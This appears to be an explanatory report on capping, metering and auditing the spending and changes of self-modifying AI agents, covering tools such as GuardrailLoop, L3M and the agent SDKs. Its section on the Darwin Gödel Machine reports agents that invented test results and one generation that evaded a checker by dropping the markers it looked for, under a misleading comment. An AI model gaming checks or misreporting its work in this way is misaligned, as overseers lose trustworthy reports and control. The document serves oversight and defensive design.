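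Two systems with the same allowance can improve by different amounts, depending on how they pick parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to pick agents that score well themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks agents whose descendants score well, on the theory that a mediocre agent may still be good at producing better ones. It rates each agent by pooling the agent's test results with those of all its descendants. If an agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and each of its two children solved 7 of 10, the agent's rating is 18/30, or 60%, although its own score is 40%.

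After each test, it can also switch to testing a different agent or create a new one, rather than testing every child on a fixed batch of tasks. A child that keeps failing therefore uses less of the budget.

Wang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with the same models and 800 evaluations each. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231 CPU-hours, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517, less than half as many. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 27.1% in 2,385 CPU-hours and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5% in 347.

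The difference in accuracy on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, so it could easily be chance. The difference in hours is large, but the gap might be smaller under a dollar cap on model use. Wang and colleagues counted the hours for which they had allocated processors, which presumably include time spent waiting for the model to reply. Part of the saving also came from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from doing less work.

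Even so, an operator who sized a CPU-hour cap for the first system would have given the second more than twice the time it needed. A new search method is therefore a reason to reconsider the cap. Some agents, including Hyperagents, can edit parts of their own search procedure, so the old cap could become too loose even if the operator changes nothing.

The gains also depend on the task. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA's loop on mathematics and science questions that one of its models could already answer well, performance improved only marginally. Some of the additions meant to help the model reason may even have hindered it.

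### Why a dollar cap loosens over time

A dollar cap limits the number of attempts only through the price of each one. If an attempt costs a fifth as much next year, the same cap will allow five times as many.

Estimates differ on how quickly the cost of a given level of AI performance falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by the prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best value. Their estimate for software engineering, the closest to the work of a self-modifying agent, is the weakest because it is based on 21 data points from 19 models. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported a faster decline of 13-fold in a year.

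Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in token prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from a model of constant ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Almost all of this decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at a similar price. The posted prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year.

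The table applies each rate to an iteration that costs $467 today, as SICA's did on average, and a cap that stays at $2,000.

| Assumed yearly fall in price | Source | Cost of an iteration after a year | Complete iterations for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $467 | 4 |
| 7% (same model, posted price) | Zhu | $434 | 4 |
| 40% (per token, same ability) | Zhu | $280 | 7 |
| 5-fold (per benchmark result) | Gundlach and colleagues | $93 | 21 |
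| 10-fold (per benchmark result) | Gundlach and colleagues | $47 | 42 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI | $36 | 55 |

The estimates differ so much partly because they are for the prices of different things. For each task, an operator pays the price per token times the number of tokens used. Newer models often write much more before they answer, so a lower token price doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. A task can also become cheaper at the same token price if a model needs fewer tokens to complete it.

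Zhu tried to measure the trend in cost per completed task but could not tell whether the cost was falling or rising, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to be applied to all earlier months. Zhu therefore withdrew a result about cost per task that had appeared in the first version of the paper. This doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, since Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind it. Gundlach and colleagues used token counts for each benchmark run, so their figures are better evidence about tasks, but no one in this debate has measured the cost of an attempt at self-modification.

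An operator who always moves to the strongest model may see the opposite trend. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. At the low end of that range, a SICA iteration would cost $1,400 after a year, and a $2,000 cap would pay for only one. But a more capable model would run that iteration, so fewer iterations wouldn't necessarily mean less change.

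Limits on hardware time loosen too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, a unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Setting the amount

The best starting point is a small pilot, because other ways of estimating costs are unreliable. Agents are poor at predicting their own costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found only a weak to moderate correlation between agents' predicted and actual token use. Estimates based on other tasks can be worse. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new coding task from four others, the typical error was 161%.

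A single pilot run, which cost 11 cents, reduced that error to 36%. Ten runs reduced it to 25%, so most of the benefit came from the first one. To cover the average cost in 90% of the settings Smékal tested, the prediction had to be multiplied by 1.9 after one pilot run and by 1.7 after ten. Single runs varied around the average, typically by a factor of 1.34, and Smékal cites earlier work in which identical runs differed 30-fold. The pilot should use the same model settings as the real run, because going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the average cost of Smékal's runs from $0.12 to $0.56.

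Smékal's agent didn't modify itself. A pilot for a self-modifying agent has to include whole attempts, with both the edit and the scoring, and it still measures only the starting version. Later versions can cost more. SICA's fourth iteration cost 41% more per problem than the original agent, and the Infinity Machine's rejected edit doubled its costs. A twofold margin over the pilot's measurement seems reasonable until the operator has data from later versions of the agent.

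With an estimate for each part, the cap is

B = e₀ + m × n × (c + e),

where e₀ is the cost of scoring the starting agent, m is the margin, n is the number of attempts, and c and e are, as before, the costs of making and scoring a change. For an illustration, suppose SICA's four benchmarks had 50 questions each. At the starting agent's $1.91 a question, one full evaluation would cost $382. The published totals would then leave about $35 for each edit. Four attempts would need $382 + 4 × $417, or about $2,050, with no margin, and about $3,700 with a margin of two.

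In this example, scoring costs about eleven times as much as editing. Robeyns and colleagues also describe running the benchmarks as the more expensive part. An operator who budgets only for edits would have no money left to test the new versions. An operator can avoid this by reserving the scoring money before each edit and starting a new attempt only if the remaining budget covers both. In the equal-cost version of the SICA example, $133 would have been left after four iterations. That would not cover a full evaluation, so it would have been sensible to stop there.

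How many attempts to allow depends on how much people can review as well as on money. SICA's gains came in jumps, so its results don't show a clear point where further attempts stopped being worthwhile. A practical limit is the number of changes that someone will actually read before the next review. Capping attempts separately from spending also prevents a fall in prices from allowing more attempts.

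The cap also needs a review date. If prices fell steadily by a factor of 10 a year, they would halve in less than four months. Even if they fell by a factor of 13, a cap reviewed every quarter would allow up to about 1.9 times as much use by the next review. But Zhu's index fell unevenly. Half of its total decline came in February and September 2025, when new models entered the data, and it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. A change of model should therefore trigger a new pilot and a new cap, even if the next review isn't due.

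## Enforcing a limit while the agent runs

A budget cap works only if a program checks spending against it often enough to stop the run in time. This is hard because nobody knows the exact cost of a model call until it finishes. To handle this, the program can set aside the most a step could cost before starting it.

### Reserving money before each step

For every model call or paid command, the meter does five things in order:

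1. It estimates the most the step could cost.
2. It reserves that amount, or refuses the step if too little money is left.
3. It lets the step run.
4. It records what the step actually cost.
5. It releases the rest of the reservation.

Suppose a run has a cap of $20 and has spent $19.40. The agent requests a call that sends 50,000 tokens to a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the meter limits the reply to 20,000 tokens. The input will cost $0.15 and the longest possible reply $0.30, so the meter reserves $0.45 of the remaining $0.60. The reply is only 4,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.21 and the meter releases the other $0.24. Spending is now $19.61. If the agent requests another call of the same size, the meter refuses it because the call could cost $0.45 and only $0.39 is left.

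A simpler meter only checks before each call that spending is still below the cap. It would have allowed the second call, and a full-length reply would have brought the total to $20.06. With such a meter, spending can exceed the cap by up to the cost of one call. The Infinity Machine's check, as Ganesan describes it, compares past spending with the cap, so it has this weakness.

The estimate has to be an upper limit, not an average. For a model call, the meter can count the input before sending it and set a maximum length for the reply. A self-modifying agent can rewrite the code that builds its requests, so the protected meter should measure the actual request and set the reply limit itself. Commands need a time limit instead. If a command can run for up to ten minutes on a machine that costs $6 an hour, the meter reserves $1 and kills the command if it is still running after ten minutes.

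Reserving the maximum also means refusing some steps that would have fitted within the cap. The second call in the example would have cost $0.21 if its reply had been as short as the first. An operator can use some of the leftover budget by lowering the reply limit as the run nears its cap, but this may cut off a long answer.

### When the check comes after the call

Some widely used software checks spending even later. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a dollar cap, off by default, in the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Anthropic's Claude models. The SDK compares spending with the cap after each response arrives, because the token count that determines the price comes with the response. The response that reaches the cap still completes, and Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for it.

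The overshoot can be large compared with a small cap. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set a $0.05 limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked for a 5,000-word essay. The program finished the essay in a single response, and the run cost $0.152, about three times the limit. This was one informal test, but the result fits Anthropic's description.

The same overshoot hardly matters for a large cap, since ten cents is only 0.005% of $2,000. An operator who runs one agent at a time can usually accept a late check and set the cap slightly low. The overshoot becomes serious when calls are long and expensive, or when many agents spend from the same budget at once.

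### GuardrailLoop's accounting rule

Ma and Wu wrote an accounting rule for unfinished work and tested it in GuardrailLoop (September 2026), the testbed with a fixed catalogue of permitted changes. GuardrailLoop simulates an agent that trains a robot model to fold shirts. In each round, the agent chooses tasks, prepares data, trains the model and scores it, and may then adopt up to two changes from the catalogue. The simulation uses fixed rules instead of a language model to plan the work, and measures compute use in simulated GPU-hours.

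The budget belongs to a policy that people set at the start and that the system checks before every stage. Ma and Wu require that, at every point in the record,

H_settled + H_in-flight ≤ B,

where B is the cap, H_settled is the cost of work that the record has closed, and H_in-flight is the cost that unfinished work has run up so far. When a piece of work finishes, its cost moves from the second term to the first and the sum stays the same. In a system that pays for model calls, the second term should include the reservations for calls still under way, since their cost is not yet known.

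The words "at every point" matter because a run can end under its cap by luck. Suppose a meter with a $20 cap lets two calls run at once when each could cost up to $15, and each costs only $5. The final total is $10, but longer replies could have raised it to $30, which is over the cap.

From this rule, Ma and Wu derive how many further training steps a run can afford. Let H be everything spent so far, including the unfinished work, e the cost of the scoring still to come, and r the cost of one more training step. After n more steps and the scoring, the total will be H + nr + e. This must not exceed B, and n must be a whole number, so the largest number of steps is

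n = floor((B − H − e)/r),

where floor means rounding down. Neither r nor e is negative, so spending can only rise on the way to this total. If the final total fits under the cap, every earlier one does too.

If H + e is already more than B, the formula gives a negative number of steps. Rounding it up to zero would not help, because the remaining budget would not cover even the scoring. Subtracting e reserves the money for scoring.

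The formula has to be applied again whenever the number of GPU-hours per step changes. In GuardrailLoop, an operator can restart a run with a different number of GPUs or a different step length. The table applies the formula to the settings in Ma and Wu's tests, assuming a cap of 20 GPU-hours, with 1 already used and 0.2 needed for scoring. It leaves out the separate limit on how long a round can last.

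| Setting after the restart | Cost of a step (GPU-hours) | Steps that fit | Total with scoring | Total if the run took 18 steps anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 15 minutes (unchanged) | 1 | 18 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 8 processors, 15 minutes | 2 | 9 | 19.2 | 37.2 |
| 8 processors, 30 minutes | 4 | 4 | 17.2 | 73.2 |
| 2 processors, 7.5 minutes | 0.25 | 75 | 19.95 | 5.7 |

At the old rate of GPU use per step, 18 steps fit under the cap. If a meter approved all 18 before the restart and didn't recalculate, and each step then used 4 GPU-hours, the total would reach 73.2 GPU-hours, more than three times the cap. An outdated rate can also leave budget unused. In the last row, the run would stop after using 5.7 of its 20 GPU-hours.

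A self-modifying agent can change its cost per step without restarting, as the Infinity Machine's rejected edit did. So a meter should recalculate that cost after every accepted change, and an approval for "18 more attempts" should lapse when a new generation takes over.

### What the GuardrailLoop tests establish

To test the rule, Ma and Wu crashed runs after the first training step and restarted them with changed settings. They used four sequences of changes, one with a second crash and a second change, and ran each with ten random seeds. In all 40 runs, recorded GPU use stayed within the 20 GPU-hour cap throughout, and the run still completed its scoring.

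They also tested a kill switch, which lets an operator stop a run before it reaches its cap. They sent a kill request at the first, fifth or twelfth training step, again with ten seeds each. All 30 runs stopped without charging for another step and resumed only after an explicit command cleared the request.

In a further 200 runs without restarts, Ma and Wu set caps of 20, 40, 80 and 160 GPU-hours. No run exceeded its cap by more than about 10⁻¹⁴ GPU-hours, which is a rounding error. The runs used an average of 19.4 GPU-hours under the cap of 20, 39.6 under the cap of 40 and 80.0 under the cap of 80, so reserving GPU-hours for scoring left very little unused. Under the cap of 160, the runs reached their target and stopped at an average of 103.0 GPU-hours.

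These results are good evidence that the program does its arithmetic correctly in the cases tested, but weak evidence about a real bill. The simulator has the exact cost of each step in advance, whereas the cost of a model call depends on a reply that doesn't exist yet. A real meter would therefore have to reserve more and would leave more unused. The same program also recorded the costs and supplied the figures for checking them. Ma and Wu call these internal checks, not independent metering, and they don't treat the 40 and 30 successes as estimates of a failure rate.

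The formula also assumes that the record contains every charge, that scoring costs no more than e, and that no other work starts without a reservation. An agent that runs several sub-agents at once can easily break the last assumption.

### Several agents, one budget

Suppose eight sub-agents share a budget with $3 left. Each checks the balance, sees $3 and starts a call that costs $2. Together they spend $16, which is $13 more than was available, because none of the checks accounted for the other seven calls.

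One remedy is a single meter that checks the balance and makes the reservation as one indivisible operation. The first request reserves $2 and leaves $1, and the meter rejects the other seven. Any sub-agent can reserve whatever is left, but one runaway sub-agent can use up the money the others need, and all work stops if the meter fails.

The other remedy is to lend each child part of its parent's budget when the child starts. The child can then spend its loan without further approval, but it can't spend its siblings' shares. Splitting a small balance can make the shares too small to use. If a parent split $3 equally among eight children, each would get $0.375, and none could make a $2 call. The parent would do better to start one child, wait for it to finish and take back what it didn't spend.

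*L3M*, a system from Amazon researchers for running trees of agents, lends budgets in this way. It measures them in model calls, or "fuel". If a parent has 100 calls, uses 20, and lends 30 to one child and 25 to another, it has 25 left, so *L3M* rejects a third child's request for 30. When a child retires, its loan goes back to the parent. Either the parent or a person sets an agent's budget, which is stored in a file that the agent can't write to.

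The system's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. They proved that after a parent makes a batch of loans,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's limit).

In the example, 30 + 25 + 25 = 80, which is within 100. The loans in a batch therefore can't create new budget, no matter how many children receive one.

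The paper's summary states the result more broadly, as a limit on what a whole tree of agents can spend, but its appendix shows that the proof covers only one batch of loans. A guarantee for an entire run would need a further proof about later loans, returns and changes. For instance, the current proof wouldn't rule out a fault that returned calls to the parent after the child had already used them.

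The proof in *L3M* also assumes that the Lean checker and compiler, the operating system and the model provider's interface work correctly. *L3M* lets a person give an agent an unrestricted command line, which would put that agent outside the guarantees on file and network access. A person also has to set the fuel limit. Without one, only the provider's bill limits a session. Fuel is measured in calls, so an operator who wants a spending limit also has to cap the cost of each call. For example, a hundred calls capped at $0.45 each can cost at most $45.

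The evidence for *L3M*'s budgets is a proof about one operation in the code it runs. Its published experiments measured task success and the cost of reviews, not whether budgets held. GuardrailLoop has been tested on complete runs, but in a simulator, and it has no proof about the program itself. Neither has been shown to keep a tree of real agents within a monetary limit.

### Limits in two widely used kits

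In the Claude Agent SDK, sub-agents' spending counts towards the main agent's cap. Once spending reaches the cap, the SDK starts no more sub-agents and stops any that are running in the background. Those sub-agents can still spend money before they stop, which adds to the overshoot.

According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, sub-agents run in the background by default, so the main agent can keep working and start others in parallel. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports default limits of 20 sub-agents at once and three layers of sub-agents below the main agent. If the main agent and 20 sub-agents each had a $0.45 response under way when spending reached the cap, spending could exceed the cap by 21 × $0.45, or $9.45. An operator could leave that much headroom or allow fewer sub-agents.

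OpenAI's Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run. In each turn, the model replies and the program carries out any tool calls in the reply. The default limit is 10 turns, according to Tessl, which publishes documentation for software packages. OpenAI's guide *Running agents* explains that exceeding the limit raises an error that ends the run, unless the developer has supplied code that returns a substitute answer. The guide describes no spending cap, so an operator who wants one has to put a meter between the agent and the model.

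*claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party Rust kit on docs.rs, can respond to an exceeded budget by stopping before the next call, by logging a warning and continuing, or by switching to a cheaper model. Only stopping enforces a budget cap. The warning is just an alert, and switching models slows the spending without ending it. In a self-modifying agent, a new generation might also score worse because of the cheaper model, and the gate could then reject a good edit.

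| Kit | Unit | Default | When the limit applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Dollars, as estimated by the kit | No limit | After each model response | Stops with an error, after a possible overshoot |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns | No limit | When the run reaches the number set | Stops with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | When the run exceeds the number set | Stops with an error or a substitute answer |
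| OpenAI Agents SDK | Time for one tool call | Set for each tool | When the call runs too long | Can raise an error |
| Third-party Rust kit | Money | Stop | Before the next model call | Stop, alert or cheaper model, as configured |

The Claude kit sets no cap on a run by default. OpenAI's default limit of 10 turns stops a loop but, like any limit on the number of calls, controls cost poorly.

Both kits apply these limits to a single run or conversation. In the Claude kit, a command that clears the conversation also resets the spending count to zero. When a program resumes a session, the reported total includes the earlier spending, but according to Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, that spending doesn't count against the new cap. A cap across successive generations of an agent therefore needs a separate meter that adds up the runs.

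In both kits, the cap is an option in the code that starts the agent, so this code needs to be protected. An agent that could edit it could raise the cap, clear the conversation or start a new run.

### Half-finished changes

A budget cap can stop an agent in the middle of an edit. Suppose a self-modification renames a function in one file and updates three others that use it. If the run reaches its cap after the second file, the modified agent may not start.

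A run can also end in an error after finishing its edit. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that fixes a failing test in four turns. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads the code in the second, edits the code and reruns the tests in the third, and reports the result in the fourth. With a limit of two turns, the run would stop before the edit. With a limit of three, the agent would complete the fix, but the run would end with an error and no final report. An operator can't tell from the error whether the agent changed anything.

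The safest arrangement is to let the agent edit only a copy of itself. The running generation stays unchanged, and once the gate accepts the copy, protected code switches to it in a single operation. If the run stops early, the operator deletes the copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine works roughly like this, since each parent stays in the archive unchanged. GuardrailLoop installs all the changes from a round with one entry in its record, so if the run stops, either all of them are in place or none are.

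Agents that edit files directly need a way to undo their work. Before *L3M* changes a file, it saves the old contents in Git, a system that stores versions of files. It groups the saved contents at the end of each turn, so an operator can take the agent back to an earlier turn and restore every file its file tools have changed since. Rolling back can't withdraw code the agent has published or undo web requests and commands that have already run, and the saved contents last only until Git clears out old data.

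Rollback should not depend on the agent, because an agent that has reached its cap can't pay for the model calls it would need to undo its changes. Ordinary protected code can restore files without calling a model. The meter should still reserve a small part of the budget for shutting down rented machines and writing the last log entries.

Partial results should be labeled. When a sub-agent in the Claude kit reaches its own turn limit, the kit marks its output as partial and returns it, and the main agent can resume the sub-agent later. OpenAI's kit doesn't mark a substitute answer unless the developer adds a label, so a scorer might treat it as the agent's best attempt. For a self-modifying agent, the log should record that the cap ended the run, and the gate should treat the new generation as untested rather than failed.

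### Continuing after a stop

An operator may decide to give a stopped run more money. In its current guide, OpenAI separates failures, such as reaching the turn limit, from planned pauses, such as waiting for a person's approval. A paused run should continue from its saved state, not start as a new turn. The same treatment would suit a budget stop. The run would keep its spending total when it resumed, and a person would raise the cap by a stated amount. Starting a new run with a fresh cap would hide the work's total cost.

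The agent should not be able to raise its own cap. In GuardrailLoop, nobody can change the budget during a run, although an operator can change the number of processors. In *L3M*, an agent can never grant anything to itself. A fixed cap like GuardrailLoop's is easier to check, but if a run reaches the cap when it is nearly finished, the operator has to abandon it or start another. For most operators, it seems better to let a named person outside the run raise the cap, and to log the old and new caps and the reason for the change.

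The log should also show that the approval came from that person. Otherwise, an agent that can write to the approval file could enter a manager's name. GuardrailLoop records names for its approvals but doesn't verify them, and Ma and Wu list authenticated approvals among the requirements for a real deployment.

### Costs the meter never sees

Even a meter that the agent can't edit may give the wrong total. The Claude kit estimates its dollar figures from a built-in price list. They can differ from the bill if prices change, the kit doesn't recognise a model or the provider applies a billing rule the kit doesn't include. Anthropic recommends the figures for approximate budgeting and warns against basing financial decisions on them. The cap presumably relies on the same estimates and so has the same errors.

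Operators who build their own meter on top of the kit can also undercount usage. The messages that arrive during a run include a count of output tokens, but this count is a placeholder from before the model wrote its reply. The real count comes with the final result. A meter that adds up the placeholders would miss most of the output, and output made up half the cost in Smékal's runs. One of the token counts in the final result also leaves out everything the sub-agents used, though the estimated total in dollars includes it. If the program crashes, all of these figures may come back as zero.

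A crash can also leave it unclear whether a call cost anything. Ma and Wu point out that if the meter's machine fails after sending a request but before recording the result, the record looks the same whether or not the provider did the work. If the agent repeats the request, the operator may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the work may never get done. The meter should keep the original reservation until the provider's records show whether the call was charged, and make a second reservation if the agent tries again.

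Some spending bypasses the meter. An agent may start a rented machine that keeps running after the agent stops, or use a paid service for which the meter has no price. GuardrailLoop's meter has a similar gap because it charges for a step only after the step has run. After a power failure, the system might repeat work that had already used electricity and processor time but was never recorded. Ma and Wu therefore advise operators to set separate caps on money and energy before using such a system for serious work.

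The provider's bill is the best check on the meter, even though it arrives too late to stop a call. If the bill for a week is 10% higher than the meter's total, a $2,000 cap allows about $2,200 in spending. Until someone finds the cause, the operator should lower the cap to about $1,800.

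## Recording each change in a log people can trust

The event log should record what the agent changed and whether the change worked, because a spending meter shows only what a run cost. An outsider should be able to use the log, without help from the agent or its developers, to rebuild the generations before and after a change and explain why one replaced the other.

### What an entry has to contain

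The following entry records one accepted self-modification. The agent, the person and all the numbers are invented.

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE
Entry:                 1204
Time:                  2 October 2026, 14:07:31 UTC
Event:                 self-modification accepted
Parent:                generation 37, files 8c1f...e2
Child:                 generation 42, files 5a90...7b
Model:                 example-model, August 2026 version; weights unchanged
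Text difference:       tools/search.py, line 12
                       - MAX_RESULTS = 500
                       + MAX_RESULTS = 50
Reason (agent's):      Long search results fill the model's context, and
                       the agent then loses track of its task.
Evidence:              entries 1131, 1140 and 1166 (three failed tasks,
                       each with over 400 search results)
Prediction (agent's):  cost per task falls by at least 10%; score holds
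Score:                 24 of 60 tasks before, 26 of 60 after
Cost per task:         $0.82 before, $0.69 after
Cost of this attempt:  $1.10 to propose and edit, $41.40 to score
Scored by:             protected scorer, version 9; entries 1171 to 1202
Approved by:           gate, version 4; then R. Ortiz, for difference 77d0...31
To undo:               restore generation 37; no outside actions to reverse
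Previous fingerprint:  b4e6...09
```

The codes after "files" are fingerprints, also called hashes. A program calculates each one from a file's contents, and changing even one character gives a different result. A stranger can therefore check that the stored files are the ones the agent ran. The text difference has to be exact because a description such as "improved the search tool" would fit many different edits.

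The agent should write its prediction before scoring starts, so that it can't fit the prediction to the result. In the example, the cost per task fell by 16%, as predicted. The two extra solved tasks mean little, since chance can easily move a score out of 60 by about four tasks.

The log also needs to record rejected changes. If an agent tries 20 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing the gate by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who saw only the accepted edit would overestimate the evidence for it.

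The approval identifies a person and includes a fingerprint of the text difference. Similarly, when a person approves a file of build commands, *L3M* stores a fingerprint of the exact contents that the person read, and any later edit cancels the approval. The same rule would prevent an agent from getting approval for one self-modification and installing another.

Undoing a change gets harder as later generations build on it. If the agent has reached generation 57, restoring generation 37 also discards everything learned in between. The operator could instead reverse only the edit to the search tool, but later code might depend on it. The reversal is therefore a new self-modification, which needs its own tests and log entry.

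### Four kinds of record

Developers use the word "log" for several different records, and having one of them doesn't make up for lacking another.

| Record | Contents | Question it answers | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every model call, tool call and result, in order | What exactly happened? | Which of thousands of events mattered |
| Summary | A short account by a person or a model | Where should a reader look first? | Anything its writer missed or got wrong |
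| Version-control history | Successive versions of the files and the differences between them | What changed in the agent? | What the agent did with the changed files |
| Metrics file | Scores, costs and times | Did the agent get better or cheaper? | Why the numbers moved |

SICA's score on the SWE-bench questions fell by 17 percentage points at iteration 13 and recovered at iteration 14. The metrics file is enough to find the drop, but a reader would need the version history to see what the agent had edited and the raw trace to see how it failed the questions.

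A summary can leave out an important detail. Robeyns and colleagues gave SICA's overseer a text version of the run with the long passages shortened, to save space in the model's input. An error near the end of a long test report might therefore never reach the overseer. Each line of a summary should list the numbers of the log entries it is based on, so that readers can check the original.

### The agent that invented its test results

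The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a false account of its own tests. Zhang and colleagues report that their model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes stopped calling tools when its input grew very long. Instead, it wrote a command and plausible output as ordinary text. In their published example, the model listed six tests, wrote that all six had passed and concluded that the fix worked, but the agent had not run any of them.

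Sakana AI developed the system with university researchers, and its web article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the invented results became part of the agent's context, the text that the model receives with each call. As a result, the agent later acted as if its changes had passed, although the successful test in the record never took place. The article presents this as a way of gaming the reward, while the paper calls it hallucination. Neither gives a rate, and the case doesn't establish that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

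The researchers then had the system try to fix the fault. Over 150 iterations, they scored each new generation on three SWE-bench tasks. A generation could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in all its model calls.

Generation 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors had first improved the recording of tool calls, and later versions tried fixes such as deleting invented tool output from the model's replies. Generation 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped logging the markers the checking program looked for.

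Its edit looked like routine tidying. The new code still recorded the name, input and result of each tool call, but in a different format, and a comment described the change as a switch to a structured format. Anyone who relied on the comment or the score would have accepted the edit. According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught it quickly because the archive preserved every change. The agent could not edit the code that maintained the archive, so it couldn't remove the evidence from the archive.

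Protected code should therefore run the tests and record the command, its output and whether it succeeded. A reader who saw the agent's claim that six tests passed could then look for the command and find no record of it. The agent can still add notes to the log, which are often useful, but the log should label them as the agent's claims. The invented entry above labels the reason and the prediction this way.

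Approvals need the same protection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the policy required a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and the server had issued none. The agent's log alone seemed to show that the firm had followed its policy, but the server's log showed that it had not. A separate service should likewise issue each approval for a self-modification and keep its own list.

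### Agents whose state comes from the log

Most agents keep their state in ordinary files and write a separate log, so the two can disagree. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that instead calculates the agent's current state by going through its stored events in order, much as a bank can calculate a balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals.

Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a time, the name of whatever produced it and, if another event caused it, a pointer to that event. Suppose event 150 changes an agent's rule from "search the web first" to "read the supplied files first". Calculating the agent's state from the first 149 events gives the old rule, and including event 150 gives the new one. The agent has no other copy of its rules, so any change to them has to appear in the log.

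To replay a run, ActiveGraph goes through the events again without calling the language model, since the model might answer differently the second time. It stores every reply under a fingerprint of the whole request and reuses that reply when the same request comes up. In strict mode, it also runs the agent's routines again and stops at the first event that differs from the recorded one. In permissive mode, which is the default, it makes a new model call and continues if someone has edited a prompt.

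A fork copies the log up to a chosen event and continues from there as a separate run. To test the rule change, an operator could fork the run after event 149, apply the new rule in the fork, run it to the end and have ActiveGraph list how the two outcomes differ. If a run has 200 steps and the fork starts at step 150, the operator pays only for steps 150 to 200, so a fixed budget covers more comparisons. One comparison is weak evidence because model replies vary, so the operator should run each branch several times before attributing the difference to the rule.

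Nakajima demonstrates the system with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. A reader can trace each claim in the final reports back to the model request behind it. The demonstration uses recorded replies, so anyone can repeat it and get an identical log. This is good evidence that the reconstruction works in this example. However, Nakajima did not build or measure a self-improving agent, and presents the advantages for self-modification as possibilities the design allows, not as results.

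The design also has drawbacks. ActiveGraph can't start a replay from a saved midpoint, so replaying a run of a million events means going through all of them. A replay doesn't resend emails, but no fork can take back an email that the original run sent. The agent's rules come from the log, so anyone who can edit the log can edit the agent. Such a log needs stronger protection than one that people only read.

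*L3M* also builds the model's input from a log, and only *L3M*'s program can add to that log, not the agent. The program saves a record of each action before starting it, so after a crash the log still shows which actions the agent requested, though it may not show whether they finished. If an operator returns the agent to an earlier turn, *L3M* logs the return and keeps the entries for the abandoned turns.

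### A hash chain in five entries

Even if the agent can't write to the log, someone with access to the storage might edit it later. A hash chain makes many such edits visible. Each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint covers both its contents and that earlier fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for signed records of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping.

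The made-up chain below uses a simplified fingerprint that readers can check by hand. Each entry records the cost, in cents, of one step in a self-modification. Its fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of that cost and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Step | Cost | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after a full rewrite |
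|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read earlier results | 35 | 7 × 0 + 35 = 35 | 035 | 035 |
| 2 | Propose a change | 12 | 7 × 35 + 12 = 257 | 257 | 257 |
| 3 | Run the tests | 240 | 7 × 257 + 240 = 2,039 | 039 | 839 |
| 4 | Review the difference | 18 | 7 × 39 + 18 = 291 | 291 | 891 |
| 5 | Write the report | 50 | 7 × 291 + 50 = 2,087 | 087 | 287 |

Suppose someone tries to hide $2 of spending by changing the cost in entry 3 from 240 cents to 40. A program that checks the chain calculates 7 × 257 + 40 = 1,839 and keeps the last three digits, 839, which don't match the stored fingerprint, 039. If the editor also changes the stored fingerprint to 839, the check fails at entry 4, where 7 × 839 + 18 = 5,891 gives 891 instead of the stored 291.

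Deleting entry 3 also breaks the chain, because entry 4 would then follow entry 2 and need the fingerprint 817. Swapping entries 2 and 3 breaks it at once, since the test entry would need the fingerprint 485 in its new position.

Two kinds of edit can go undetected. If someone deletes entry 5, the first four entries still form a valid chain, so the chain alone doesn't show that a fifth entry existed. Someone can also change entry 3 and recalculate every fingerprint after it, which produces the last column of the table and passes every check. To detect this change, a reader would need to have kept the original final fingerprint, 087.

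The toy method has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so forging a match is easy. A real log uses a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to forge a match for it. But a better function doesn't stop someone from rewriting the whole log, since they can use the same function to recompute the fingerprints. GuardrailLoop's hash chain has this limit. The system rejects edited or missing entries but would accept a history that someone had completely rewritten and rehashed, so Ma and Wu call it "tamper evidence, not tamper proof".

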